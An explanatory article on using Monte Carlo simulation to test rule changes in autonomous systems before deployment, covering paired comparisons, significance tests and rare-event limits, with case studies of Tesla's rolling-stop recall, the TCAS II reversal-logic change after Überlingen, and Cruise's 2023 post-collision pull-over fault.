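# Monte Carlo simulation as a check on rules for autonomous systems before deployment, and its limits for rare and adversarial events

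## What is a Monte Carlo check of a proposed rule?

Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by drawing inputs at random, running a model on each draw and averaging the results. Engineers use it to estimate how often an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft collision-avoidance computer, will be involved in harm before it enters service. They also use it throughout the system's working life to decide whether to change one of its rules. They run the system through many thousands of simulated situations under the old rule and the new one, and count the harmful outcomes under each. The accuracy of the comparison depends on how well the simulation matches the real world. Random draws also tend to miss very rare dangers, and they are a poor model of an attacker, who chooses the situation deliberately.

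### Rules and exception rules

A rule is an instruction that determines what an autonomous system does under stated conditions, such as "Come to a complete stop at a stop sign." An exception rule lets the system depart from another rule under listed conditions. For example, one might allow a collision-avoidance computer to reverse the advice to climb that it has just given a pilot.

The carmaker Tesla released a clear specimen in October 2020. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta), gained a function under the name "rolling stop", which let a car pass through an all-way-stop junction, where every approach has a stop sign, without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists seven conditions:

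1. Someone had enabled the function in the software's settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way-stop junction.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (about 9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
7. Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

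If all seven held, the car rolled through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph. Otherwise, the old rule applied and the car stopped completely.

The fourth and fifth conditions depend on what the car detects, which may differ from what is there. If the cameras miss a cyclist, the fifth condition is met just as if the road were empty. The software also needs further tests to decide what counts as "relevant" and "sufficient". The exception can therefore fail because the list of conditions is too permissive or because the car misjudges whether they are met.

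Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the function on 53,822 cars by a software update. It knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths from the function, but wrote that entering such a junction without a full stop "may increase the risk of collision". NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), the letter acknowledging the recall, describes the danger similarly. Neither statement includes an estimate of how much the risk would increase, and fifteen months without a known collision are little evidence of that unless we also know how often cars used the function. A Monte Carlo check estimates the increase, for example as the number of additional dangerous encounters the exception would cause in 100,000 approaches.

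### The steps of the check

The designers state the new rule, define the failure they will count, and choose a distribution of scenarios. They then draw scenarios from that distribution, run the old and new rules on them, compare the failure counts, and decide whether to adopt the new rule. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, describe the core of this sequence as standard practice for driverless cars.

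Stating the rule means writing it precisely enough for a computer to execute. A phrase like "sufficient visibility" has to become a distance in metres or some other test the software can run.

A failure is the harmful outcome that the designers count. They have to define it before the runs begin, because after seeing the results they could pick a definition that favors their rule. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recommend writing the definition in a formal language. In their aviation example, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. For cars, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, measured the shortest time to collision during each run and treated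 the run as dangerous when that time fell below a threshold. Such a threshold gives more events to count than crashes would, but using it requires assuming that near misses and crashes rise and fall together.

The collision rate also depends on what is counted. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) counts a run once if it contains any collisions, no matter how many, and keeps a separate rate for collisions of one chosen type. Designers of a rolling-stop rule might well want a separate rate for collisions with pedestrians.

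A scenario is one complete simulated situation, made up of the starting conditions, the behaviour of others and random disturbances such as errors in the sensor readings. The scenario distribution assigns a probability to each possible scenario. For example, Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, calculate this probability by multiplying the probability of the starting state by the probability of each disturbance that follows. The designers choose what counts as random. Innes and Ramamoorthy let only the car's perception errors vary in their lane-change experiments, whereas O'Kelly and colleagues varied the starting positions, the speeds and the driving styles of the surrounding cars, and learned those styles from recordings of highway traffic. Results from the two distributions therefore measure different things, even for the same car.

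The simulator is the program that plays out a scenario. It moves the other road users, supplies the system with sensor readings and computes the results of the system's actions. Corso and colleagues call this black-box testing, because testers need only the system's inputs and outputs, not its inner workings. The method can therefore be used on large neural networks, which nobody can analyse line by line.

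For the last step, the designers need a standard, also set in advance. According to Corso and colleagues, testers call a system safe if they have either explored the possible disturbances adequately and found no failure, or estimated a failure probability below an acceptable threshold. For a rule change, the designers can use a more modest standard and ask whether the new rule does worse than the current one.

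### The estimate and its error

Plain Monte Carlo means drawing scenarios directly from the scenario distribution and taking the share that fails as the estimated probability. If *k* of *N* runs end in failure, the estimate is

p̂ = k / N

and its standard error is

SE = √( p̂ (1 − p̂) / N ).

The standard error is the typical distance between this estimate and the value that an endless series of runs would approach. When failures are rare, 1 − p̂ is close to 1, and the formula simplifies so that the standard error of a count of *k* failures is about √k. For twelve failures, this is about 3.5, whether they occurred in ten thousand runs or ten million. Halving the standard error of the estimate takes four times as many runs. Small probabilities therefore require many runs to estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that 100 runs will probably show no failures if the probability of failure is one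 in ten thousand.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. If the simulated car brakes more sharply than the real one would, or the distribution contains too few cyclists, the estimate converges to the wrong value, and the standard error still shrinks as more runs are added.

### Comparing two rules on the same scenarios

Suppose the designers of a driverless car want to add a rolling-stop exception to its full-stop rule. They define failure as a conflict, in which the car and another road user come within one second of colliding. They sample 100,000 approaches to a junction and simulate each one twice, once under each rule. The full-stop rule results in 12 conflicts, and adding the exception results in 19. Ten of the approaches end in conflict under both rules.

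| | Conflict under the exception | No conflict under the exception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict under the full stop | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| No conflict under the full stop | 9 | 99,979 | 99,988 |
| Total | 19 | 99,981 | 100,000 |

This design is a paired comparison, in which the designers test both rules on the same scenarios and examine the 11 where the outcomes differ. In two of these, the exception removed a conflict, perhaps because a car that keeps rolling does not surprise the driver behind it. The other nine are induced failures, which occur under the new rule but not under the old rule in the same scenario.

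The exception brought seven more conflicts in all. To see whether seven is a lot, the designers need the standard error of the difference, and here pairing pays. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the general formula. Write Y₀ for the outcome of one scenario under the old rule and Y₁ for its outcome under the new one, each being 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average difference Δ̂ over *N* paired scenarios then has the variance

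Var(Δ̂) = ( Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀) ) / N.

The covariance term measures how much the two outcomes vary together. For rare failures, the formula reduces to adding and subtracting counts. If the designers had drawn separate scenarios for each rule, the covariance would be zero and the variance of the difference in conflicts would be about 12 + 19 = 31, giving a standard error of about 5.6. A difference of seven could then easily be due to chance. Pairing subtracts the ten shared conflicts twice, which reduces the variance to about 12 + 19 − 20 = 11 and the standard error to about 3.3. Separate draws would need about 2.8 times as many approaches to reach the same precision.

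The difference of seven is now a little over two standard errors, but whether that suffices depends on the test. If the exception made no difference to the overall risk, each of the 11 differing approaches would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as nine to two, in either direction, would then be 134/2,048, or about 0.065. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this exact sign test does not establish that the exception is more dangerous.

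Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, computed that test's behaviour for 9,595 combinations of sample size and probabilities and found it too cautious. Its false-alarm rate averaged about 2 per cent, when up to 5 per cent was allowed. They prefer a variant, the mid-p test, which gives half weight to the observed split. On the junction data, the mid-p test gives about 0.039 and the common large-sample approximation about 0.035. Their samples had at most 100 pairs, far fewer than 100,000, but all three tests use only the pairs that differ, and 11 is a small number in either setting. The verdict depends on which test is used, so the matter is still open.

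More runs would help. If the same proportions held in 200,000 approaches, the split would be 18 to 4 and the exact test would give about 0.004. But the designers should fix the new total beforehand, because a team that keeps adding runs until the figure drops below 0.05 will eventually reach that threshold by chance.

Even before any test comes out significant, the designers can replay the nine induced failures and look for a common cause. If a parked van hid the cyclist in six of them, the visibility condition is too loose, and they can tighten it and run the simulation again.

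All this assumes that both runs contain the same scenario. Simulators take their chance events from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. Modelers usually give both runs the same seed, but Buffalo and colleagues explain why that can fail. Suppose a car that stops waits at the line for two more seconds, and during that time the simulator uses extra random numbers for the pedestrians nearby. Every later event then receives a different number from the one it received in the rolling run, so a van that turned left in that run might now go straight on, for reasons unrelated to the rule.

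Each rule's own failure rate remains a sound estimate, but the runs share fewer conflicts, the standard error rises back towards 5.6, and a failure counted as "induced" may only reflect reshuffled random numbers. Buffalo and colleagues, who work on epidemic models, propose computing each random number from the seed and a label for its event, so that the order of events no longer matters. They also describe a simple placebo test, in which a change uses extra random numbers but alters nothing else. If the outcomes differ, the pairing is broken, though it may also be broken when they agree.

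Pairing helps more when the change being tested is small. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves that the gain depends on a positive correlation between the two outcomes, and that this correlation weakens as the change grows. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) simulated births and maternal deaths with and without a preventive treatment, and found that the paired results were closer together when the treatment covered 10 per cent of cases than when it covered 90 per cent. Pairing often works well for exception rules, because a long list of conditions leaves most scenarios unaffected.

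### What simulation adds to proof, track tests and road tests

A mathematical proof covers every scenario in its model, which sampling cannot do. But proof becomes difficult as systems grow, and it requires a definition of correct behaviour. O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can write one for driving. A car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck may or may not have acted correctly, depending on whom it endangered, so they call correctness "a concept defined by its exceptions". Track tests use real tyres and sensors, but cover only the scenarios a crew can stage. Road tests add real traffic, but they expose the public to the risk being studied, and O'Kelly and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a car's safety this way takes hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. Simulation is less realistic, but it can cover many more scenarios,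 and it can repeat the identical approach to a junction under both rules, which no road test can do. The global rules for automated driving that a United Nations forum approved in June 2026 require manufacturers to prove their systems by "simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials", as WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported, and to show that their virtual test tools are credible.

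## Has such a check ever decided a real rule change?

Yes, simulation combined with other evidence decided a rule change in TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that airliners carry. In 2004 and 2005, American and European engineers ran millions of simulated encounters between aircraft to decide whether to change the rule for when the system may reverse advice it has already given a pilot. The change went into the next version of the software, and the engineers published enough of their work for outsiders to follow the decision from the first failures to the final standard.

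### The advisory and the rule for reversing it

TCAS II sends radio queries to nearby aircraft. A transponder on each aircraft replies with its altitude, and TCAS II calculates how soon that aircraft will be at its closest. When that time drops below a threshold, the pilot receives a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. The threshold is typically 25 to 30 seconds (Chludzinski 2009, *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*). If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two systems coordinate over a data link to give opposite instructions, so one pilot hears "Climb" and the other hears "Descend".

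By default, TCAS II keeps the direction it first chose. That becomes dangerous if one pilot ignores the advisory or flies the opposite way, so an exception rule permits a reversal. Version 6.04a of the software allowed reversals only against aircraft without TCAS. Version 7, from 2000, extended them to encounters between two equipped aircraft (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*).

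Normally only one reversal could occur per encounter, and there were further conditions. Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, a study for the European air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes three that mattered for two equipped aircraft:

1. Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal. The other aircraft then followed suit.
2. An aircraft had to be at least 100 feet above the other before its advice could change to "Climb", or at least 100 feet below before it could change to "Descend".
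3. The computer had to predict that the current advice would leave too little vertical separation. It made this prediction as if its own pilot were obeying.

### How the exception failed

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were flying level at about 36,000 feet on converging tracks near Überlingen in southern Germany. At 21:34:49 a controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS) advised a climb and the Boeing's advised a descent. Both crews descended. The controller repeated the instruction, and TCAS advised the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, 36 seconds after the first advisories, without either TCAS having reversed its advice.

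According to Chabert, TCAS had worked as specified, but the reversal rule had not served its purpose. Engineers call this pattern a vertical chase. Both aircraft climb or descend at similar rates and stay at nearly the same height. The height condition blocks a reversal while they are within 100 feet of each other vertically. In the aircraft whose crew is not following an instruction to climb, the computer keeps predicting the effect of that climb and may calculate that its advice still works.

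Simulations had revealed the fault more than two years earlier. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008) dates its discovery to a EUROCONTROL project in early 2000. A real case followed over Belgium in July 2001, when one pilot descended against an advisory to climb and TCAS reversed the advisory only a second before the aircraft were closest. Radar data put them 108 feet apart in height. By 2006, Zeitlin and colleagues knew of twelve such incidents in Europe, Japan and the United States, most of which were found because someone was monitoring for them.

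### Two drafts of a new exception

EUROCONTROL's engineers had written a first remedy, change proposal CP112, in 2000. It let the computer detect that its own pilot was flying against the advisory, and made a reversal easier in that case. But it could help in only about half of the target encounters, because only the computer on the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal. If the pilot of the other aircraft was the one flying against the advisory, the computer with the power to start a reversal detected no problem, since its own pilot was obeying.

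CP112 also made some outcomes worse in encounter class 8 of the US airspace model when one pilot did not follow the advisories. Another part of the draft, meant to block reversals that bring two aircraft closer together when both pilots follow their advisories, sometimes blocked useful reversals too.

The engineers decided against abolishing the priority of the lower address because aircraft with the new software would have had to coordinate with aircraft still flying the old versions. Their enhanced proposal, CP112E, kept the priority but had each computer also calculate the vertical miss distance, the predicted difference in height at closest approach. In the real incidents that the team analysed, this figure was low aboard both aircraft, so the computer with priority could detect a vertical chase even when its own pilot was complying.

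In the 2004 version, this test led to a reversal only under a list of conditions:

1. At least 10 seconds had passed since the first advisory, and at least 4 remained before closest approach.
2. The aircraft were less than 600 feet apart vertically.
3. Both were climbing or both were descending, each at more than 1,000 feet per minute.
4. On the most pessimistic reading of the other aircraft's vertical speed, the miss distance would be under 120 feet.
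5. The test had succeeded in at least two of the last three computing cycles.
6. The current advice would leave too little separation, and the reversed advice would leave the aircraft on the correct side of the other.

The ten-second wait gave the crew time to obey the first advisory, and the repeated test prevented one bad reading from causing a reversal. If the miss-distance test found no need to reverse, the computer checked whether the pilot of its own aircraft was flying against the advisory. If so, it projected the aircraft's path from its actual vertical speed instead of assuming compliance. CP112E also relaxed the 100-foot condition, and it resolved all the class 8 encounters that the US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied as examples of CP112's harm.

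### How the engineers compared the rules

RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, referred the proposal to an expert committee, whose findings appear in RTCA's *Safety Analysis of Proposed Change to TCAS RA Reversal Logic* (2005). Three groups ran the main simulations: the US research organisation MITRE, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and a European team from the company Sofréavia and the French air-navigation service.

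Aviation engineers call a scenario an encounter and a distribution of scenarios an encounter model. They derive these models largely from radar recordings. Zeitlin and colleagues list five models. MITRE drew 1,086,000 encounters per run from a model of US airspace. Lincoln Laboratory drew 1,000,000 from a European model and 1,140,000 from the standard model of ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency. The ICAO model represents no actual airspace, but it is a more severe test of the reversal rule. Lincoln Laboratory also drew 250,000 from a fourth model, which consisted of encounters prone to vertical chases. The fifth model supplied worst cases for separate stress tests.

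The engineers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, a breach of the 500-foot and 100-foot limits described earlier. They estimated that about one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

Simulated pilots behaved in one of three ways. A standard pilot waited five seconds and then accelerated at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft reached the advised vertical speed. A slow pilot waited nine seconds and then, in the Lincoln Laboratory and European runs, climbed or descended at no more than 500 feet per minute. A non-responding pilot flew the path set by the encounter model, regardless of any advisory. Pairing a standard pilot with a non-responding one produced vertical chases whenever the non-responding pilot's path ran against the advisory.

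The main measure was the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with TCAS) / P(near mid-air collision without TCAS).

A risk ratio of 10 per cent means that TCAS removes 90 per cent of the risk. To calculate the ratio, the engineers had to run the same encounters with and without TCAS, so they stored the encounters for reuse. They counted induced failures, which here means those that happen only with TCAS, as well as resolved failures, which TCAS prevents, and unresolved failures, which happen either way. The same terms apply when a newer version of TCAS is compared with an older one.

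The risk ratio is the sum of an unresolved part and an induced part. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) report a risk ratio of 9.85 per cent for the old rule with one pilot not responding, made up of 5.36 per cent unresolved and 4.49 per cent induced. The induced part, nearly half of the remaining danger, came from encounters that would have ended without a failure if neither aircraft had carried TCAS.

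### The results with one pilot not responding

When both pilots complied, CP112E made almost no difference. The risk ratio stayed at 2.3 per cent on the US model, and in Lincoln Laboratory's runs it stayed at 2.0 per cent on the European model and 1.0 per cent on the ICAO model. When one pilot did not respond, it fell in every comparison:

| Encounter model | Simulated by | Old rule | CP112E | Relative reduction |
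|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | MITRE | 9.7% | 8.1% | 16% |
| European | Lincoln Laboratory | 23.1% | 20.2% | 13% |
| European | European team | 19.0% | 16.8% | 12% |
| ICAO | Lincoln Laboratory | 42.2% | 32.0% | 24% |
| ICAO | European team | 11.0% | 7.0% | 36% |

These averages include many encounters in which no reversal was needed. Lincoln Laboratory found that CP112E cut near mid-air collisions by 46 per cent on the model of vertical chases. The reduction was about 24 per cent in the lowest altitude band, where advisories come 15 to 20 seconds before closest approach and leave little time to detect that a pilot is not following them. When pilots responded slowly, the overall reduction was about 10 per cent. The European team also found that the rate of induced failures on the ICAO model fell from 22.7 to 12.2 per billion flight hours.

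The teams agree on the direction of the change but differ widely on the level of risk. On the ICAO model, Lincoln Laboratory found that the old rule left 42.2 per cent of the original risk, while the European team found that it left 11.0 per cent. With about a million encounters per run, chance is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

The settings differed in some respects. MITRE's figures are for aircraft that report their altitude in steps of 100 feet, while Lincoln Laboratory's runs on the European model used steps of 25 feet. Chabert's team assumed perfect surveillance of the other aircraft and added altimeter errors after the simulation. Espindle and colleagues note that Lincoln Laboratory and EUROCONTROL each used their own implementation of the European model. Two rows with the same model name therefore come from different programs.

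Differences between the airspaces may explain part of the gap between the American and European figures. Espindle and colleagues compared the European model with a newer US one, in which more of the aircraft in encounters fly level (60 to 75 per cent, compared with 35 to 55 per cent in the European model). TCAS is worse at tracking the height of an aircraft that is changing its vertical speed. Against an aircraft without TCAS, the old rule had a risk ratio of 10.8 per cent if that aircraft flew level and 16.1 per cent if it did not.

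This effect looks too small to explain the whole gap. In the US model, 70 per cent of those aircraft flew level, which gives an average of about 12.4 per cent. Lowering the share to 45 per cent, the middle of the European range, would raise the average only to about 13.7 per cent, still below Lincoln Laboratory's figure of 23.1 per cent for such encounters on the European model. Zeitlin and colleagues print both teams' results for the ICAO model without explaining the difference.

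If a regulator had required a risk ratio below 15 per cent on the ICAO model, whether CP112E passed would therefore have depended on which team ran the simulation. The comparison between the old and new rules is more reliable because each team kept its settings fixed when it changed the rule. But the teams shared some encounter models, the standard pilot model and the definition of failure, so the five rows are not independent confirmations.

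### Why the verdict depended on pilots

A lower average risk can hide new failures, so the engineers also calculated two rates that separate gains from losses. The status-quo risk is the rate of failures under the old rule that the new rule would have prevented. The upgrade risk is the rate of failures under the new rule that the old rule would have prevented. In the rolling-stop example, the two conflicts that the exception removed would count towards the status-quo risk, and the nine failures it induced would count towards the upgrade risk.

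Lincoln Laboratory plotted the upgrade risk and the status-quo risk against the share of advisories that pilots follow. On the European model, the old rule was safer if pilots followed every advisory. The upgrade risk was then about one per ten billion flight hours, and the status-quo risk was about a thousand times smaller. The two risks were equal at about 99 per cent compliance. Below that, the status-quo risk soon rose to about seven times the upgrade risk. It reached a maximum of 5.2 per billion flight hours, whereas the upgrade risk never exceeded 1 per billion.

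Compliance was an input to the simulation, so more runs could not have shown whether real pilots' compliance was above or below 99 per cent. The answer came from a radar sensor at Lincoln Laboratory, which had been recording advisories and aircraft movements around Boston since 1994. Its records showed that most pilots there did not respond promptly and correctly, and that a relatively high percentage moved in the wrong direction. Compliance was therefore far below the crossover, and the engineers did not need a precise rate.

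They had much weaker data on how often vertical chases occurred. Their estimate of 4.7 per million flight hours came from two events in fourteen months at one airline, which EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) identifies as British Airways. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 17 per million, a thirtyfold range. Zeitlin and colleagues multiplied the central estimate by a 0.46 per cent chance that such an event ends in a collision, and estimated one collision every four years in European airspace.

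The case for acting held even at the lower end of the confidence interval. Chabert and Drévillon put the combined risk from this fault and a second one at 27 collisions per billion flight hours, more than 25 times the tolerable rate, which implies a limit of about one per billion. At the lower end of the interval, vertical chases alone would still cause about 2.6 collisions per billion flight hours, if the 0.46 per cent figure is right.

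### Worst cases and a reading of the code

For the stress tests, the Federal Aviation Administration's technical centre timed the manoeuvres of simulated aircraft to create the worst situations for TCAS. Chludzinski examined about 8.4 million of these encounters and looked at those in which the old and new software had different outcomes. Engineers have since automated the search for worst-case situations, a method called adaptive stress testing.

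Early in this work, Lincoln Laboratory found that CP112E unexpectedly made some encounters worse when both pilots complied. It traced the problem to a part of the proposal meant to suppress harmful reversals when both pilots comply, which Chabert's team had refined on about sixty theoretical encounters. Nobody had observed such reversals in real flights, so the designers withdrew that part to avoid delaying the rest of the change.

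The stress tests of the final software gave these counts:

| Situation | Failures only under the old software | Failures only under the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

The new software included a second change, CP115, which replaced the confusing advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Chludzinski attributed only 40 of the 648 prevented failures to CP115. The counts are not estimates of risk, because these encounters did not come from a realistic distribution.

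The 23 new failures with pilots who followed advisories match the drawback that the crossover had indicated, and individual encounters showed the cause. In most of them, an aircraft moving vertically at 5,000 feet per minute received an advisory to go the other way. While it was still changing direction, the computer misclassified the situation as a vertical chase and issued an unnecessary reversal. In 21 of the 23, both aircraft reported altitude in 100-foot steps, which Chludzinski expected to be rare with the new software. She judged the new failures undesirable but not alarming.

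Specialists from Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory also reviewed the proposed code by hand, independently of the simulations. According to Zeitlin and colleagues, they found a few significant logical errors. The reviewers also traced the connections between the changed code and the rest of TCAS, and confirmed that CP112E affected other functions only through the existing reversal logic. A code review can catch an error in a seldom-used branch of a program that may leave a risk ratio unchanged even after a million simulated encounters.

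### From recommendation to service

The committee recommended the change, and by 2008 the American and European standards bodies had included it and CP115 in the standard for TCAS II version 7.1. Chabert and Drévillon calculated that equipping the whole European fleet would reduce the risk of a collision caused by the two faults from one every three years to one every twelve. They compared fifteen schedules for introducing the software. Only the fastest would complete the transition before the date by which the calculated risk implied another collision. FlightGlobal reported that the European Commission agreed that a fleet-wide upgrade was urgent.

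Espindle and colleagues then tested version 7.1 on the new US encounter model, which was based on nine months of nationwide radar data. With one pilot not responding, the risk ratio fell only from 9.85 to 9.61 per cent, a relative reduction of about 2 per cent, compared with 16 per cent on MITRE's older US model. But the crossover disappeared. Version 7.1 was safer at every level of compliance, which made the case for upgrading simpler. Espindle and colleagues attributed its small advantage among fully compliant pilots mainly to CP115.

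In March 2012, twelve years after simulations first revealed the fault, the American business-aviation association NBAA (2012) was briefing operators on the changes in version 7.1.

### The same kind of check on a successor

Version 7.1 later became the benchmark for ACAS Xa, its potential replacement. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the two systems on simulated close encounters. The simulations skipped uneventful flight, and the encounters were equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. That is about 2,400 years of European traffic at the 12.5 million flight hours a year given by Zeitlin and colleagues. The underlying radar data, though, covered just over 12 million flight hours, nearly all from 2015 and 2016.

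When pilots followed their advisories, ACAS Xa improved safety by 16 to 24 per cent, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. When one pilot did not respond, it improved safety by about 47 per cent. The new system also issued about 60 per cent fewer advisories.

Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, ACAS Xa was less effective than TCAS II when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system. EUROCONTROL judged this loss acceptable because it was about a tenth the size of the overall benefit, and because ACAS Xa performed better when one pilot failed to respond. ACAS Xa also gave advisories in 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS II. The missing alerts were all in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no resulting harm.

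EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa for European operations and asked for monitoring in service, because future traffic might bring risks that the simulated encounters did not contain. In *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed introducing the system. It then issued a formal Opinion in favour of letting aeroplanes fly with either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1.

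## How many simulated runs does a rare danger require?

With plain Monte Carlo, a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs to measure equally well. A few thousand runs are enough for a common failure, but one that kills someone once in a hundred million miles can be too rare to measure with either simulation or road tests.

### Relative error

A standard error of one in a million is negligible for a car that fails once in a thousand trips. For a car that fails once in a million trips, it makes the estimate useless. Engineers therefore look at the relative error, which is the standard error divided by the quantity estimated. If the true failure probability is *p* and the team makes *n* independent runs, then

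relative error = √( p(1 − p) / n ) / p = √( (1 − p) / (np) ) ≈ 1 / √(np).

The precision of the estimate depends on the expected number of failures, *np*. A hundred expected failures give a relative error of 10 per cent, and 25 give 20 per cent. If *p* is one in a million, a hundred expected failures take 100 million runs. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026), estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10 per cent takes 10ʳ⁺² runs, which is the same rule in powers of ten. Even with an error of 10 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 20 per cent on either side of the estimate.

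Whether 100 million runs are practical depends on how long each run takes. At one second per run, they take about 28 hours on a thousand processors. But Monteiro and colleagues note that some industrial models need up to several days of computing for a single run. At one day per run, the same thousand processors would take about 270 years.

To test a change of rule, the designers can use a paired comparison, running each scenario under both the old and new rules and counting only those whose outcomes differ. Suppose a new exception causes a failure in two of every ten million scenarios and prevents none. In the exact sign test, at least six scenarios must differ, all in the same direction, for the p-value to fall below 0.05. To have an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least six, the designers must run enough scenarios to expect about eight, which means 40 million scenarios, each run twice.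 If the exception also prevents some failures, they need more scenarios.

### When no run fails

A team that sees no failures in *n* runs gets an estimate of zero, with a calculated standard error of zero. That is obviously too optimistic, but the clean record does set an upper limit on the failure probability. The chance that all *n* runs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

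(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3 / n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if one run fails and about 6.3/n if two fail.

| Failure probability | Runs for 10% relative error | Time on 1,000 processors at one second per run | Runs without failure needed to show it is no higher |
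|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 17 minutes | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 28 hours | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3.2 years | 3 billion |

The test in the last column requires relatively few runs, but a system's failure probability must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A system exactly at the limit has only a 5 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. With half that failure probability, the chance of passing is 22 per cent, and with a tenth of it, 74 per cent. A team that expects its system to be only a little safer than the limit should plan a longer test that allows some failures.

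### Cruise's rule of pulling over after a collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities until October 2023. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule its cars followed after a collision. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stopped and stayed where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. As with Tesla's rolling stop, these conditions depended on what the car detected.

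On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco while a pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The pedestrian crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph. She then entered the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car sent its braking command half a second later. It hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel.

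The software classified this as a side impact. It relied on the objects the car was tracking just before the collision, and it had been losing track of the pedestrian for two seconds. The car's body also hid much of her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation include an employee's explanation that the car had detected a minor collision, after which the design permitted it to pull over.

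The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, then stopped because one wheel was slipping against her legs, which the software misidentified as a fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and simulating comparable situations. On 26 October it concluded that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. The filing includes no calculation for this range.

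If such events occur at random, once every *d* miles on average, the chance of at least one in *m* miles is 1 − e^(−m/d). In 5 million miles, Cruise's chance of meeting one was 39 per cent at the high end of its estimated rate and 5 per cent at the low end. Fortune (2023) quoted a Cruise spokeswoman in mid-October on the company's record "over 5 million miles", and GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles In California In 2023* (2024) gives up to 5 million driverless miles by late October. If Cruise had driven nearer 4 million miles by 2 October, the chances were 33 and 4 per cent.

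Cruise was therefore more likely than not to reach 5 million miles without discovering the fault. By the rule of three, 5 million miles without such an event would have shown only that these events occur less than once per 1.7 million miles. That limit is six to sixty times the rate that Cruise later estimated. The fleet would have needed 30 million event-free miles to rule out a rate of one event per 10 million miles, and 300 million to rule out one per 100 million. GM Authority's *GM's Cruise Racks Up 4 Million Driverless Miles* reports a pace of just over a million miles a month. At that pace, the fleet would have taken about two and a half years to drive 30 million miles and about 25 years to drive 300 million.

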